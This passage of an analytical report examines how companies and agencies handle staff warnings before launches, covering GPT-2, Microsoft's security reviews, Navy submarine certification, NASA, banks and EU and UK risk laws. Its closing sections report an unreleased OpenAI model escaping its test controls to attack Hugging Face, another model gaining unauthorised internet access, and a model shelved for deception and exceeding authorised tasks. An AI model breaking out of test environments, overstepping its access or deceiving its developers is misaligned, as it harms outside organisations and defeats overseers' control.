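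Other findings supported the original concern. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for groups including white supremacists and jihadists. OpenAI's software detected the full model's text with about 95 percent accuracy, which the company considered too low to rely on alone.

The lack of observed misuse is weaker evidence than it seems. OpenAI admitted that it could not easily observe governments or skilled criminals. It also withheld the full model from the public until the end of the nine months, so that period cannot show what would have happened after an immediate release. But withholding the model could not keep the technology secret. Students at two universities independently reproduced GPT-2, and one group published its version, partly to show that it could be done.

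Many academic researchers thought at the time that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger of GPT-2, and some suspected a publicity stunt (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). OpenAI later moved closer to the critics' view. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* cites GPT-2 as an example of treating systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power" and connects this caution to the company's former belief that AI would reach human-level ability in a sudden leap.

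Miles Brundage, who helped plan the release and later led policy research at OpenAI, rejected this account. He said the decision had not depended on belief in a sudden leap, and that releasing the model in stages was consistent with OpenAI's current practice of learning from each release. He worried that the company was now demanding "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before it would act on a concern. Both sides have an interest in the argument, since Brundage was defending his own work and OpenAI its policy of releasing models and learning from their use.

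The predicted wave of misuse did not appear in 2019, but OpenAI's decision to delay the full release of GPT-2 was still reasonable. GPT-2 was a research model, not a commercial product, so the delay did OpenAI little harm. It inconvenienced outside researchers, but it gave OpenAI and its partners time to study the risks.

The staff who had worried about misuse were partly right about the next model, GPT-3. By 2022 OpenAI had stopped hundreds of people trying to misuse it. The company had prepared mainly for political disinformation and malicious code, but many of these people wanted to advertise dubious medical products or role-play racist fantasies. OpenAI had also limited the length of GPT-3's answers to prevent long misleading articles, but found this had little effect on violations. Staff who warn of misuse can therefore be right that people will abuse a product but wrong about how, which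 leaves managers with safeguards against the wrong abuse.

### What waiting cost Google

A company loses more by withholding a commercial product. After Google held back its chatbot Meena, OpenAI reached the public first with ChatGPT. It is hard to say how much business Google lost by waiting, because Meena might have failed or caused a scandal. But Google did lose the chance to introduce such a product at its own pace, and it later released Bard in a hurry. Holding Meena back may have made Google less willing to be cautious with Bard.

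A delay also does less good when a rival already offers a similar chatbot, because people who want to misuse one can use the rival's. The students who reproduced GPT-2 reduced the benefit of OpenAI's delay in the same way, on a smaller scale.

### A worked example

A hypothetical company plans 100 launches, 10 of which would lead to serious misuse. Its reviewers flag 8 of those 10, but also 27 of the 90 harmless ones, so 8 of their 35 warnings, or 23 percent, are right.

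Suppose a harmful launch would cause $50 million of damage, and a delay would let staff prevent 60 percent of it, or $30 million. A delay costs $2 million whether or not the product is dangerous. Delaying is worthwhile if the chance of harm times $30 million is more than $2 million, so the chance must exceed 2/30, or about 7 percent. Kamin and Rachlinski's students had to apply the same kind of rule to the bridge.

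A flagged launch has a 23 percent chance of causing harm, so the company should delay it even though the warning is probably wrong. Only 2 of the 65 unflagged launches, or about 3 percent, would cause harm, so the company should let those proceed.

| Policy | Harm prevented | Cost of delays | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Delay the 35 flagged launches | $240 million | $70 million | $170 million |
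| Delay all 100 launches | $300 million | $200 million | $100 million |

The reviewers are useful even though most of their warnings are false alarms. Without them, the company would know only that 10 percent of its launches are dangerous, and its best policy would be to delay all of them. With them, it can release 65 products on time and end up $70 million better off than if it delayed every launch.

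The example also shows how the missing denominator misleads people. If the company ignored its reviewers and launched everything, reporters could investigate 10 disasters, find earlier warnings about 8, and write that staff had predicted 80 percent of them. The managers could reply that 77 percent of the warnings they received were wrong, and both statements would be accurate.

Ignoring the same warnings can be right if the figures are different. If a delay cost $8 million, perhaps because a competitor was about to launch, the chance of harm would have to exceed 27 percent (8/30) to justify it, and the flagged launches would be below that threshold. The threshold would also be 27 percent (2/7.5) if a delay still cost $2 million but prevented only 15 percent of the damage, or $7.5 million. Staff who want a delay therefore have to explain what they would do with the time. A smaller remedy,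 such as a safer default setting, may be worthwhile at a much lower risk because it costs less.

### Who pays for a wrong decision

So far the example has counted all losses equally, but they fall on different people. A delay mostly hurts the company, which loses revenue, though users also lose if they have to wait for something useful. Most of the harm from misuse falls on other people, such as the target of a scam or a child contacted by a stranger.

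Suppose the company would bear only a tenth of the $50 million damage, through lawsuits and lost customers. A delay would then save it $3 million if the launch was harmful. Financially, the company should delay only if the chance of harm exceeds two-thirds. It would therefore reject all the reviewers' warnings, although acting on them would benefit society by $170 million. Delaying the flagged launches would be profitable for the company only if it bore more than about 29 percent of the harm.

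Managers can therefore calculate correctly and still discount a warning if they leave out the harm to other people. A manager whose pay or promotion depends on a launch date may set a higher threshold for acting on a warning than the company would. Twitter's advertisers changed this calculation for paid badges, but only after the launch.

### Where the managers' defence fails

A manager can reasonably say that a risk was too small to justify a delay only if they estimated it. The estimate can be rough. In the original example, the manager only needs to know whether the chance of harm is above 7 percent, and would make the same decision at 15 percent as at 50.

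An episode at OpenAI reported in September 2026 shows the difference between weighing a risk and citing a deadline. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that two employees emailed executives to say the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to the report, the executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures. Its models later broke out of their testing environments and attacked the AI start-up Hugging Face and other organisations.

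Readers learn of these emails and the attacks together, so hindsight makes the emails look more prophetic. Nothing in the quoted passage shows that the employees predicted an attack on another company, and the executives may have assessed the danger elsewhere. But in their reported reply, the executives mention only the downside of delay, not how likely an escape was, how much damage it could do, or whether OpenAI could improve its monitoring without stopping the tests. Marcus, a longstanding critic of the company, wants its management replaced. The report alone does not justify that, but it describes executives who dismissed a concern without giving any view of the risk.

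Managers have a reason not to put such a view in writing. Like a safety study, a written estimate could become evidence against the company, and Kamin and Rachlinski's results suggest that jurors would judge the decision harshly even if the estimate was only 5 percent. But a manager without a note has to rely on memory, which hindsight also distorts. Fischhoff describes a study in which people predicted the results of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. When asked later, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. An employee who gave a warning and a manager who rejected it could both misremember in this way.

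A short note written before the launch would help later investigators judge the manager's decision to go ahead. It would need to state the estimated chance and size of the harm, what a delay could prevent, what losses the delay could cause, who would bear the harm or the losses, and why the manager chose to launch. If the company also kept these notes for launches that went well, it could count how many warnings were false alarms.

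## Which review structures have reduced harm in other fields

Some organisations in other fields require a written account of the risk before a release, and a person who objects can hold the release until somebody deals with the objection. Microsoft has reviewed software for security flaws in this way since about 2003, and the US Navy has certified submarines under a stricter system since 1963. Banks, NASA and the US nuclear regulator have given objectors varying amounts of power. None of these organisations ran a controlled trial, so the effects of their reviews are hard to separate from those of other changes at the same time.

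### Security reviews at Microsoft

In 2001 the computer worms Code Red and Nimda spread through Microsoft's products, and some customers began to reconsider using its web server. Michael Howard, a Microsoft security specialist, describes the company's response in its *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022). That October, the team behind the .NET programming tools paused development, trained everyone in security and searched for flaws. In December Howard spent two hours explaining such flaws to Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder. The next month Gates emailed all employees that when they had to choose between adding features and fixing security problems, "we need to choose security". Microsoft then stopped work on Windows and sent 7,000 programmers to special training, according to USENIX's *Musings* (2020), an editorial in a computing association's magazine.

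Microsoft turned these emergency measures into a permanent process, the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), and made it company policy in 2004. It covered any software that handled personal data, ran in an organisation or connected to a network. Lipner and Howard (2005), in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*, divide it into six stages:

1. **Requirements.** The central security team assigns an adviser, known as a "security buddy", who stays with the product until release.
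2. **Design.** The product team lists what an attacker might want, how the attacker could reach it and how likely that is, then plans defences. This is called threat modelling.
3. **Implementation.** Developers review one another's code, scan it for common errors, and feed the program malformed data to see whether it breaks.
4. **Verification.** The whole team searches the nearly finished product for flaws, including in old code that nobody has changed.
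5. **Release.** Security staff from outside the product team conduct a Final Security Review.
6. **Servicing.** Staff fix the flaws that outsiders report and work out how to catch similar ones earlier.

The adviser had to be free to report that a product broke the rules "without interference from the project team", according to Microsoft (2010). Under *Phase 5*, Microsoft's instructions for the release stage, if the adviser and the team could not agree, the adviser could not approve the product and the team could not release it. The team then had to fix the problem or appeal to senior management.

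For an appeal, the adviser and the team wrote a joint report describing the risk and why the team wanted an exception. The report usually went to both the head of the business unit and the executive responsible for security and privacy. A team that released software without the proper approval automatically failed the review, and those executives heard about it immediately.

The adviser therefore had blocking authority only until an executive ruled. Bard's reviewers at Google had much less authority, since their manager could change their evaluation. Microsoft cautioned that its published instructions were not the exact process it followed for every product. Outsiders would also need to know how often executives granted appeals to tell how much the adviser's refusal mattered.

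The timing also helped. An adviser who joined a project at the start could influence its design, whereas Facebook's safety staff reportedly learned of Facebook Live relatively late. In 2005, Microsoft held the final review two to six months before the software was complete. Its later instructions recommended holding it four to six weeks before release, which still left some time for repairs.

### Security bulletins before and after the change

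Microsoft judged the new process partly by counting security bulletins, the public notices it issued when it fixed a flaw. Microsoft reported these figures in 2004:

| Product | Periods compared | Bulletins before | Bulletins after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows Server, critical or important flaws | First 320 days on the market, 2000 version and 2003 version | 40 | 9 |
| SQL Server 2000, a database | 15 months before and after a major update | 13 | 3 |
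| Exchange 2000, an email server | 21 months before and after a major update | 7 | 1 |

Chance alone is an unlikely explanation. If each of the eight Exchange bulletins had been equally likely to fall before or after the update, a split of seven to one or better would happen only about 3.5 percent of the time. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for the Windows figures.

Other explanations are more plausible. Microsoft added the "important" rating after Windows 2000 came out, so it re-rated the older bulletins. Microsoft said in *An Update on the Windows Server 2003 Vulnerability Count* (2004) that there was "no trickery", but it was rating its own past work, and harsher ratings for the older bulletins would make it look better. In 2003 it also began releasing most of its fixes on one day each month. A single bulletin can cover several flaws, so grouping the fixes could have reduced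 the number of bulletins without making the software safer.

The figures for SQL Server and Exchange have a different weakness. They cover each product as it aged, so outsiders may already have found the easiest flaws before the update. In all three cases, the bulletins count only the flaws that people discovered.

Lipner and Howard admitted that it was "premature" to draw firm conclusions from such small samples. In a later article, *How Do They Do It?*, Howard was much more confident and wrote that the process reduced security defects by 50 to 60 percent. That is a smaller fall than in the bulletins, but he did not explain how Microsoft measured it.

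The USENIX editorial took the opposite view of Gates's campaign: "It didn't work." It acknowledged that the worms had slowed down but pointed out that administrators still had to install fixes constantly. Judging the campaign by the continued need for fixes is a demanding test, since the SDL aimed to reduce the number and severity of flaws and Microsoft never expected to remove them all. James Forshaw, an outside researcher who won a Microsoft prize for his work, thought that exploitable flaws had become harder to find over 20 years, but that there were more places to look.

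The SDL probably made Microsoft's software more secure. But Microsoft introduced training, scanning tools, threat modelling and the final review within a few years of one another, so the bulletins cannot show how much the reviewers' power contributed. Microsoft's security team thought threat modelling was the most valuable part. If attack tests during the final review found many flaws, the team took this as a sign that the earlier work had failed. The power to stop a release may have been useful mainly because it gave product teams a reason to do the earlier work.

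### Decisions outside the review

A review can work well and still miss the decision that causes the harm. In 2023 hackers linked to China read the Microsoft-hosted email of 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce departments. They used a stolen signing key, a secret code that confirms users have logged in. The key dated from 2016 and still worked because Microsoft had stopped replacing such keys by hand in 2021, after a large outage, and had not finished an automatic replacement system.

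In its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate". The board quoted Gates's email and concluded that Microsoft had drifted away from it. It also noted that the State Department, a customer, had detected the intrusion before Microsoft did.

This does not mean that the SDL had become useless. According to the 2010 guide, it covered software development, not threats to the software's everyday operation, and leaving an old key in use was an operational choice. The hackers also relied on a programming error that let a key for consumer accounts open business accounts, and a code review might have caught that error.

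Microsoft also failed to act on a warning from one of its engineers, Andrew Harris, who had found a serious flaw and alerted some sensitive customers himself. ProPublica reported that he left in August 2020, frustrated by the company's inaction. Within months, US officials confirmed that Russian hackers had carried out the SolarWinds attack, in which they used that flaw to take data from federal agencies.

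The centre that handled reports like Harris's received hundreds or even thousands a month and lacked the staff to deal with them all. ProPublica's reporter said in WFDD's *Whistleblower tells ProPublica about Microsoft's cybersecurity lapses* that product groups were often slow to make fixes because their pay depended on releasing new products and features. Harris's warning concerned an existing product, but it shows how little a formal commitment to security can do when employees are paid to prioritise something else.

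### How the US Navy certifies submarines

The submarine USS *Thresher* sank during a deep test dive on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told Congress in 2003 that *Thresher* had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure (*Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*). During its last maintenance period, workers tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, on the condition that the tests did not delay the ship. They found that 14 percent were substandard, which implies about 420 bad joints in the whole submarine. The Navy believed that at least one had probably failed and flooded the engine room.

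Two months after the sinking, the Navy created SUBSAFE, a programme with the narrow purpose of keeping water out of submarines and making sure that a flooded one can reach the surface. It gives three independent groups a part in certification:

- Programme managers oversee the building or repair of a submarine, including its cost and schedule.
- A technical authority, made up of engineers, sets the requirements and decides whether to allow any exception.
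- A safety and quality office audits the work.

Before sea trials, the programme manager presents the evidence that a submarine is safe to a senior official, with the other two groups in the room. Any of the three can stop the process until someone resolves the problem. The official must settle any dissent and confirm that they all agree. After the trials, the Navy reviews the submarine again before allowing unrestricted operations.

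The evidence is a signed record of each weld, test and inspection. If a record is missing, the Navy will not certify the work, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done". The programme manager therefore has to show that the submarine is safe, rather than an objector having to show that it is dangerous. OpenAI's testers did have to make the case against the GPT-4o update, and a vague doubt was not enough to hold the release.

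Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, or one every three years. At that rate it would have lost about 13 more by October 2003, when Sullivan testified, but it had lost only one, USS *Scorpion*, in 1968. *Scorpion* was not SUBSAFE-certified, and Sullivan said the programme would probably not have prevented the loss.

SUBSAFE is not the only reason for this impressive improvement. The earlier period includes the primitive submarines of the First World War, and design, training and navigation all improved over the century. Losses are also too rare to show which part of the programme matters most. But certification addresses the failure that probably sank *Thresher*, and no certified submarine had sunk in 40 years.

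SUBSAFE weakened after two decades of success. The Navy ordered a full evaluation in 1984, created the independent safety office in 1985, and intensified its checks after the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in January 1986. Senior reviewers found that people had become complacent and were starting to treat compulsory standards as goals. The veto existed throughout this period, but audits and outside reviewers revealed the decline. The Navy now also makes staff listen every year to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing.

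### Technical authority at NASA

NASA had begun studying the Navy's methods in August 2002. In January 2003, forty Navy staff were at the Kennedy Space Center for a week of briefings on shuttle safety when *Columbia* launched from there. A piece of insulating foam hit its left wing during the launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing from military satellites or telescopes, but managers did not pursue the request. *Columbia* broke up on its return on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died.

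In its August 2003 report, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board held NASA's organisation responsible for the accident, as well as the foam that struck the shuttle's wing. Shuttle managers controlled the schedule, the budget and much of the safety work, so the engineers who were supposed to check the programme depended on it for money. The board recommended an independent technical authority, with its own funding, to set requirements and decide every request to waive them. One of the board's models was SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme.

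NASA created such an authority, and a disagreement in June 2006 tested it. The chief engineer and the head of safety both recommended against launching the shuttle *Discovery* because foam could still come off part of the fuel tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, and both accepted his decision because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. *Discovery* landed safely in July.

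The reform had not given the two officials a final veto. But Griffin knew what they objected to, they explained why they could accept the outcome, and he took personal responsibility for going ahead. In the days before *Columbia* was lost, the people in charge had never given the engineers' fears a proper hearing. After that accident, NASA flew the shuttle 22 more times before retiring it in 2011 and did not lose another. That is encouraging but weak evidence, because NASA had lost only two shuttles in the previous 113 flights, and at that rate 22 flights would usually pass without a disaster.

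### Risk officers at banks

Banks provide more data, because their risk varies every year and their share prices give a rough measure of it. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2012; final version in the *Journal of Finance*, 2013), Ellul and Yerramilli scored large US bank holding companies on the strength and independence of their risk management.

The score combines six measures. Four concern the chief risk officer (CRO), the executive responsible for limiting the bank's losses: whether the bank has one, whether the CRO is an executive officer, whether the CRO is among the five highest-paid executives, and how the CRO's pay compares with the chief executive's. The other two are the financial experience of the members of the board's risk committee and how often the committee meets. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) describe an alternative version that also measures whether risk management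 reports to the board.

Pay serves here as a sign of standing, on the theory that colleagues find it harder to ignore someone who earns nearly as much as the chief executive. Principal component analysis, a statistical method, weights the measures so that their total captures as much as possible of the variation they share. The researchers did not choose the weights by judging which measures were important.

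The main outcome was tail risk, the average percentage fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5 percent of trading days in a year (about 12 or 13 days).

Banks with higher scores before the financial crisis had lower tail risk and fewer bad loans during it, and their profits and shares held up better. From 1995 to 2010, higher scores also predicted lower tail risk the following year. An earlier version, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), covered the 74 largest listed companies.

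But a bank may appoint a powerful risk officer because it is already cautious, in which case that caution, rather than the officer, would explain its lower risk. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to rule this out by comparing each bank with itself over time, allowing for its past risk, and using changes in other banks' scores to predict changes in its own. These methods help but cannot fully replace an experiment.

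The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) followed 94 banks from 2005 to 2015 and compared the change in risk at banks that had to add a committee or officer with the change at banks that already had them. If risk fell equally in both groups, the new committee or officer could not be the reason.

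Risk fell after the law, but the committees made no difference, and there was weak evidence that the chief risk officers slightly increased risk. A second test compared banks just above each size limit with banks just below it and found no effect from either the committees or the chief risk officers.

The two results conflict less than they appear to. By 2008 every bank in Ellul and Yerramilli's sample had a chief risk officer by their broad definition, so the differences they found that year must have come from the officers' standing and the committees. Balasubramanyan and colleagues tested whether merely having the roles mattered, and concluded that other aspects of risk management might be more important. A bank can satisfy its regulator by appointing a risk officer "without giving them any real powers", as Ellul and Yerramilli put it.

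Earlier work that Balasubramanyan and colleagues cite supports this reading. In one study, banks whose chief risk officer (CRO) reported to the board had better share returns in 2007 and 2008, while having a risk committee made no difference. In another, banks that hired a CRO took more risk with derivatives. The researchers suspected that hiring a CRO made bankers feel they had acted responsibly and were entitled to take more chances.

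### A right to object in writing

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses nuclear power plants, lets employees challenge its decisions without giving them a veto. An employee who disagrees with an established position on a safety question can file a differing professional opinion. A three-person panel, with one member chosen from the employee's suggestions, investigates and makes recommendations. A senior manager then has to answer in writing, and the employee can appeal. The rules prohibit retaliation.

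Michael Peck, a former inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used the procedure in 2013. He argued that the plant should not operate until its owner had shown that vital equipment could survive earthquakes on newly studied faults. The NRC considered his case and rejected it in 2014.

Peck did not get the result he wanted, but he got a reply that other experts could examine. Some employees at Facebook and Google never learned whether the decision-maker had seen their warning. It is much harder to tell whether the procedure has made reactors safer, because serious accidents are so rare that a change in their number would prove little. The share of objections that succeed is also a poor measure of safety, since a good regulator might rightly reject most of them.

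### Devil's advocates and premortems

Some companies may hope to benefit from dissent by changing how they run meetings, without giving anybody new powers. One method is to appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against the plan. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan tested this in 1986 by asking groups to analyse a business problem. Some groups used a devil's advocate, some debated two opposing plans, and the rest tried to reach a consensus. Evaluators rated the recommendations from both kinds of structured conflict higher than the consensus groups' recommendations, but the consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to accept the decision.

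This is evidence of better decisions, at least on paper and in a laboratory, but an assigned critic seems to be less useful than a sincere one. In 2001 Nemeth, Brown and Rogers compared people who truly disagreed with their group with people told to argue the dissenting view. The sincere dissenters prompted the others to think of more and better solutions. Listeners may discount an argument if they know the speaker doesn't believe it.

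In a premortem, members of a team imagine that their project has already failed and explain why. The idea draws on a 1989 experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, who found that people gave more reasons for an event when they treated it as certain to have happened. The researchers counted and classified the reasons but did not check whether they were right, so they did not test the claim, often repeated in business writing, that the technique makes people 30 percent better at identifying the correct reasons for an outcome.

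In a 2010 study, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins asked 178 people to assess a plan for handling a flu epidemic, using either a premortem or another method, such as listing the plan's strengths and weaknesses. The premortem reduced people's confidence in the plan the most. That helps if they were overconfident, but the researchers did not find out whether the plan would have worked or whether people went on to improve it.

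Premortems have been shown to produce more objections and doubt, but not to improve decisions. They would be most useful to a team that has overlooked a kind of abuse, as Tay's designers did. They would have done little for Twitter's paid badges, because staff had already listed the likely abuses.

### Four features compared

| | Independent reporting line | Power to stop a decision | Written answer | Protection from reprisal |
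|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Microsoft's final review** | Yes, through a central security team | Yes, until an executive rules | Written report for an appeal | Freedom from interference by the product team |
| **SUBSAFE** | Yes, with separate technical and safety offices | Yes | Signed evidence, with dissent resolved before certification | Separation from programme managers |
| **NASA since *Columbia*** | Yes | Yes, but the administrator can overrule | Objections recorded before launch | Separate funding and management |
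| **Bank risk officers** | Varies by bank | Varies by bank | Not part of the index | Not part of the index |
| **Nuclear regulator's procedure** | Partly, through a special panel | No | Yes | Formal ban on retaliation |
| **Devil's advocate or premortem** | No | No | No | Some cover, since criticism is part of the exercise |

Independent reporting lines have the most consistent supporting evidence. They were central to SUBSAFE and to the *Columbia* board's recommendations, and the banking studies also support them. Blocking authority has its strongest record in submarines, but there it was combined with strict requirements, frequent audits and a workforce that vividly remembered a disaster. Without those conditions, a company that copied the veto should not expect the same result.

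Requiring written answers takes little effort and would prevent some of the simplest failures, such as a recommendation that never reaches senior leaders. None of this research measures its effect separately. Protection from reprisal has the least evidence, because a rule against retaliation is hard to enforce. A manager can give an objector dull assignments or a poor review without mentioning the objection.

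Misuse is also harder to review than submarine construction. A Navy engineer can compare a pipe joint with a written standard, but there is no accepted limit on how much impersonation or harassment a new product may allow. Microsoft's security reviewers looked for ways to break into software, but people made the company's chatbot Tay repeat slurs just by using one of its commands.

At Microsoft, the product team and its adviser agreed at the start of a project on a "bug bar", the severity of flaw that would prevent a release, and they were never supposed to relax it. As a partial solution, a company could set similar conditions for abuse while a product is still easy to change. For Twitter's badges, one condition might have been an automated way to remove a badge from an impostor.

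## Whether laws and release rules have stopped launches

European law now requires the largest online platforms to assess some features for risk before releasing them. In April 2024 the European Commission enforced this duty against TikTok, which suspended a new rewards scheme within days. Britain has a similar law, California protects some employees who report dangers, and AI companies have written their own release rules. Only a few of these laws and rules have visibly changed a launch.

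### The EU's duty to assess risk before release

The strictest parts of the EU's Digital Services Act apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The companies that run them must assess "systemic" risks, including the spread of illegal content and harm to children, public health and elections. They must do this every year and before deploying any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks, and they must take reasonable steps to reduce the risks they find. The Commission can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. In urgent cases, it can order a company to suspend a feature while an investigation continues.

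Under the Act, a company writes its own assessment, makes the first judgement about whether a function is critical, and does not need approval to launch. The duty is therefore closer to Microsoft's threat modelling than to its Final Security Review, because the company must consider abuse before release but does not need anyone outside it to agree with the result.

TikTok Lite, a smaller version of the TikTok app, launched in France and Spain with a programme that gave people points for watching videos, liking posts, following creators and inviting friends. They could exchange the points for rewards such as Amazon vouchers. The European Commission feared the programme would encourage compulsive use, especially among children, because it doubted that TikTok could check ages effectively. TikTok said only adults could earn rewards.

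On 17 April 2024 the European Commission gave TikTok 24 hours to supply its risk assessment for the rewards programme, and TikTok missed the deadline. The Commission opened formal proceedings on 22 April and announced that it intended to suspend the programme. TikTok suspended the programme itself two days later. In August it made a legally binding commitment to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently and not to replace it with another that had the same effect.

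This was quick compared with Facebook Live, which went three years without a one-strike rule. A missing assessment was enough reason for the Commission to act, much as a missing weld record is under the Navy's SUBSAFE programme, so it did not have to prove that anyone had become addicted. But TikTok gave up little, since the scheme was new and available in only two EU countries. The settlement also left open whether TikTok had broken the law. No internal warning about the scheme is publicly known, so the case shows that a regulator can reverse a launch, but not that the law made managers listen to their staff.

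Grok, the chatbot built into Elon Musk's social network X, is a harder test because it was already established there. Around the start of 2026, people used it to turn photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images. X first limited image editing to paying subscribers, then blocked edits that showed real people in revealing clothing. On 26 January the Commission opened proceedings, partly to determine whether X had assessed the risks of Grok's features before deploying them.

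Opening a case does not establish a breach. X had also made its changes before the proceedings began, under pressure from the public and several governments, so the Digital Services Act was at most one of the causes. The Commission had already fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly because its paid blue badges misled users about which accounts the company had verified. Twitter's trust and safety staff had predicted impersonation three years earlier.

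Privacy law has a better record of delaying launches. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires a company to carry out an assessment before it uses personal data in ways likely to put people at high risk. In February 2020, Ireland's Data Protection Commission learned that Facebook planned to launch a dating service in Europe ten days later. Officials inspected Facebook's Dublin office to obtain documents the company had not provided, and Facebook postponed the launch. The service launched that October, although the regulator may not have been the only reason for the long delay.

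Google postponed Bard's EU launch in June 2023 after the Irish regulator said it had not seen an assessment. Google launched the chatbot there a month later with clearer information and more controls for users. It had released Bard elsewhere in March despite its own reviewers' reported objections. The regulator was asking about personal data, not about the dangerous advice that had worried Google's testers.

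### Britain's rule on changes and Meta's automated reviews

The UK's Online Safety Act covers a wider range of decisions. Before making any significant change to a service's design or operation, a company must carry out a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of how the change would affect the risk from illegal content. A similar duty covers risks to children if they are likely to use the service. Both duties apply to services of any size and took effect during 2025. Ofcom, the regulator, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

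In January 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation of X over Grok, partly to determine whether X had updated its risk assessment before changing the service. The investigation directly tests that duty, but it again began after people had been harmed. If a company dropped a feature because of an assessment, the public would seldom hear of it, as with other warnings that worked.

The quality of these assessments also depends on who makes them. After NPR reported in 2025 that Meta planned to automate most of its risk reviews, British child safety groups and other campaigners wrote to Ofcom, arguing that an assessment made mostly by software should not count as suitable and sufficient. Ofcom replied that it was considering their concerns and expected companies to say who had completed, reviewed and approved each assessment.

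Meta said the campaigners had misrepresented its system. It said experts had built a tool to help teams see which legal and policy requirements applied, and that AI was not deciding how risky a product was. But in October 2025 Meta cut jobs in the organisation that carried out these reviews and told staff it was replacing most manual reviews with more automated ones.

A questionnaire can work well for a familiar change, such as a new use of location data that always calls for the same safeguards, but it works less well for a danger the product team has not imagined. Human reviewers are supposed to handle novel cases, but the software has to identify those cases from the team's answers. For example, Microsoft's Tay team might honestly have answered "no" if asked whether its chatbot raised any new risks of abuse.

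European regulation may have limited Meta's plan. According to an internal announcement quoted in NPR's 2025 report, the company's European headquarters in Ireland would continue to make decisions about products and data in the EU. This suggests that regulation affected who reviewed a product, but no public evidence shows that either the old process or the new one stopped a particular launch.

### Staff warnings about testing and security at OpenAI

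An AI model can cause harm before its company launches it. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model got round the controls on a cybersecurity test and compromised systems belonging to the AI start-up Hugging Face. The attack followed the two employees' emails about poor monitoring and the executives' reply about release dates.

The evidence for this exchange is fairly strong because New York Times reporters saw the messages (*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security*, 2026). OpenAI's reply appears in 杨's Chinese summary of the article, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026). Drew Pusateri, a spokesman, said the company took every safety report seriously, had internal channels for raising concerns, had slowed some development and recognised that it needed to improve faster. His reply describes OpenAI's general practice and doesn't explain why executives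 refused these employees' request.

Employees also told the Times that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the daily security decisions, and that Sam Altman, the chief executive, was not deeply involved. If so, an employee who reached Altman may not have reached the person deciding how to run a test.

Five people told Reuters that staff had raised security concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board since before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 (AsiaOne, *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, 2026). They feared that outsiders, including foreign governments, could get details of the company's technology, partly because anyone with access to its code could see the workings of many unrelated projects. Some came to believe that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and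 Anthropic than about security.

OpenAI said it invested heavily in security and kept much of its most sensitive work in separate, restricted stores. Its spokeswoman, Elana Widmann, cited its recent actions as evidence that the programme worked. One source said that in August a senior executive, Thibault Sottiaux, had moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work. This was a large commitment, but it came a month after the Hugging Face attack and years after the first complaints.

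Most of the concerns described to Reuters were about theft, not product misuse, and they do not show that anyone predicted the July attack. But they do show that employees could still believe speed mattered more even after warnings reached the board. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote more bluntly that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

The attack also exposed a weakness in launch review. OpenAI had no plan to release the model mainly responsible, so a check just before release would never have examined it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside testers who examined only finished models could not have caught the problem either. Apollo tests AI systems for deception and sells its services to developers, so it has an interest in earlier access, but the order of events supports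 its argument.

### A shelved model and two pauses

OpenAI has since stopped a launch under its own standards. In September 2026 it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

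After the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to let problems such as deception block a release. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is the best public evidence that it kept this part of its promise. But Astra had failed its tests, so the decision does not show what would happen if experienced testers disliked a model that had passed.

The circumstances also made refusal easier. The Hugging Face attack had drawn worldwide attention, and another model had gained unauthorised internet access days before the news of the shelving. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, so OpenAI lost weeks rather than a product generation. Even so, a delay of a few weeks can hurt a company in such a competitive business, and OpenAI had been much less patient in April 2025.

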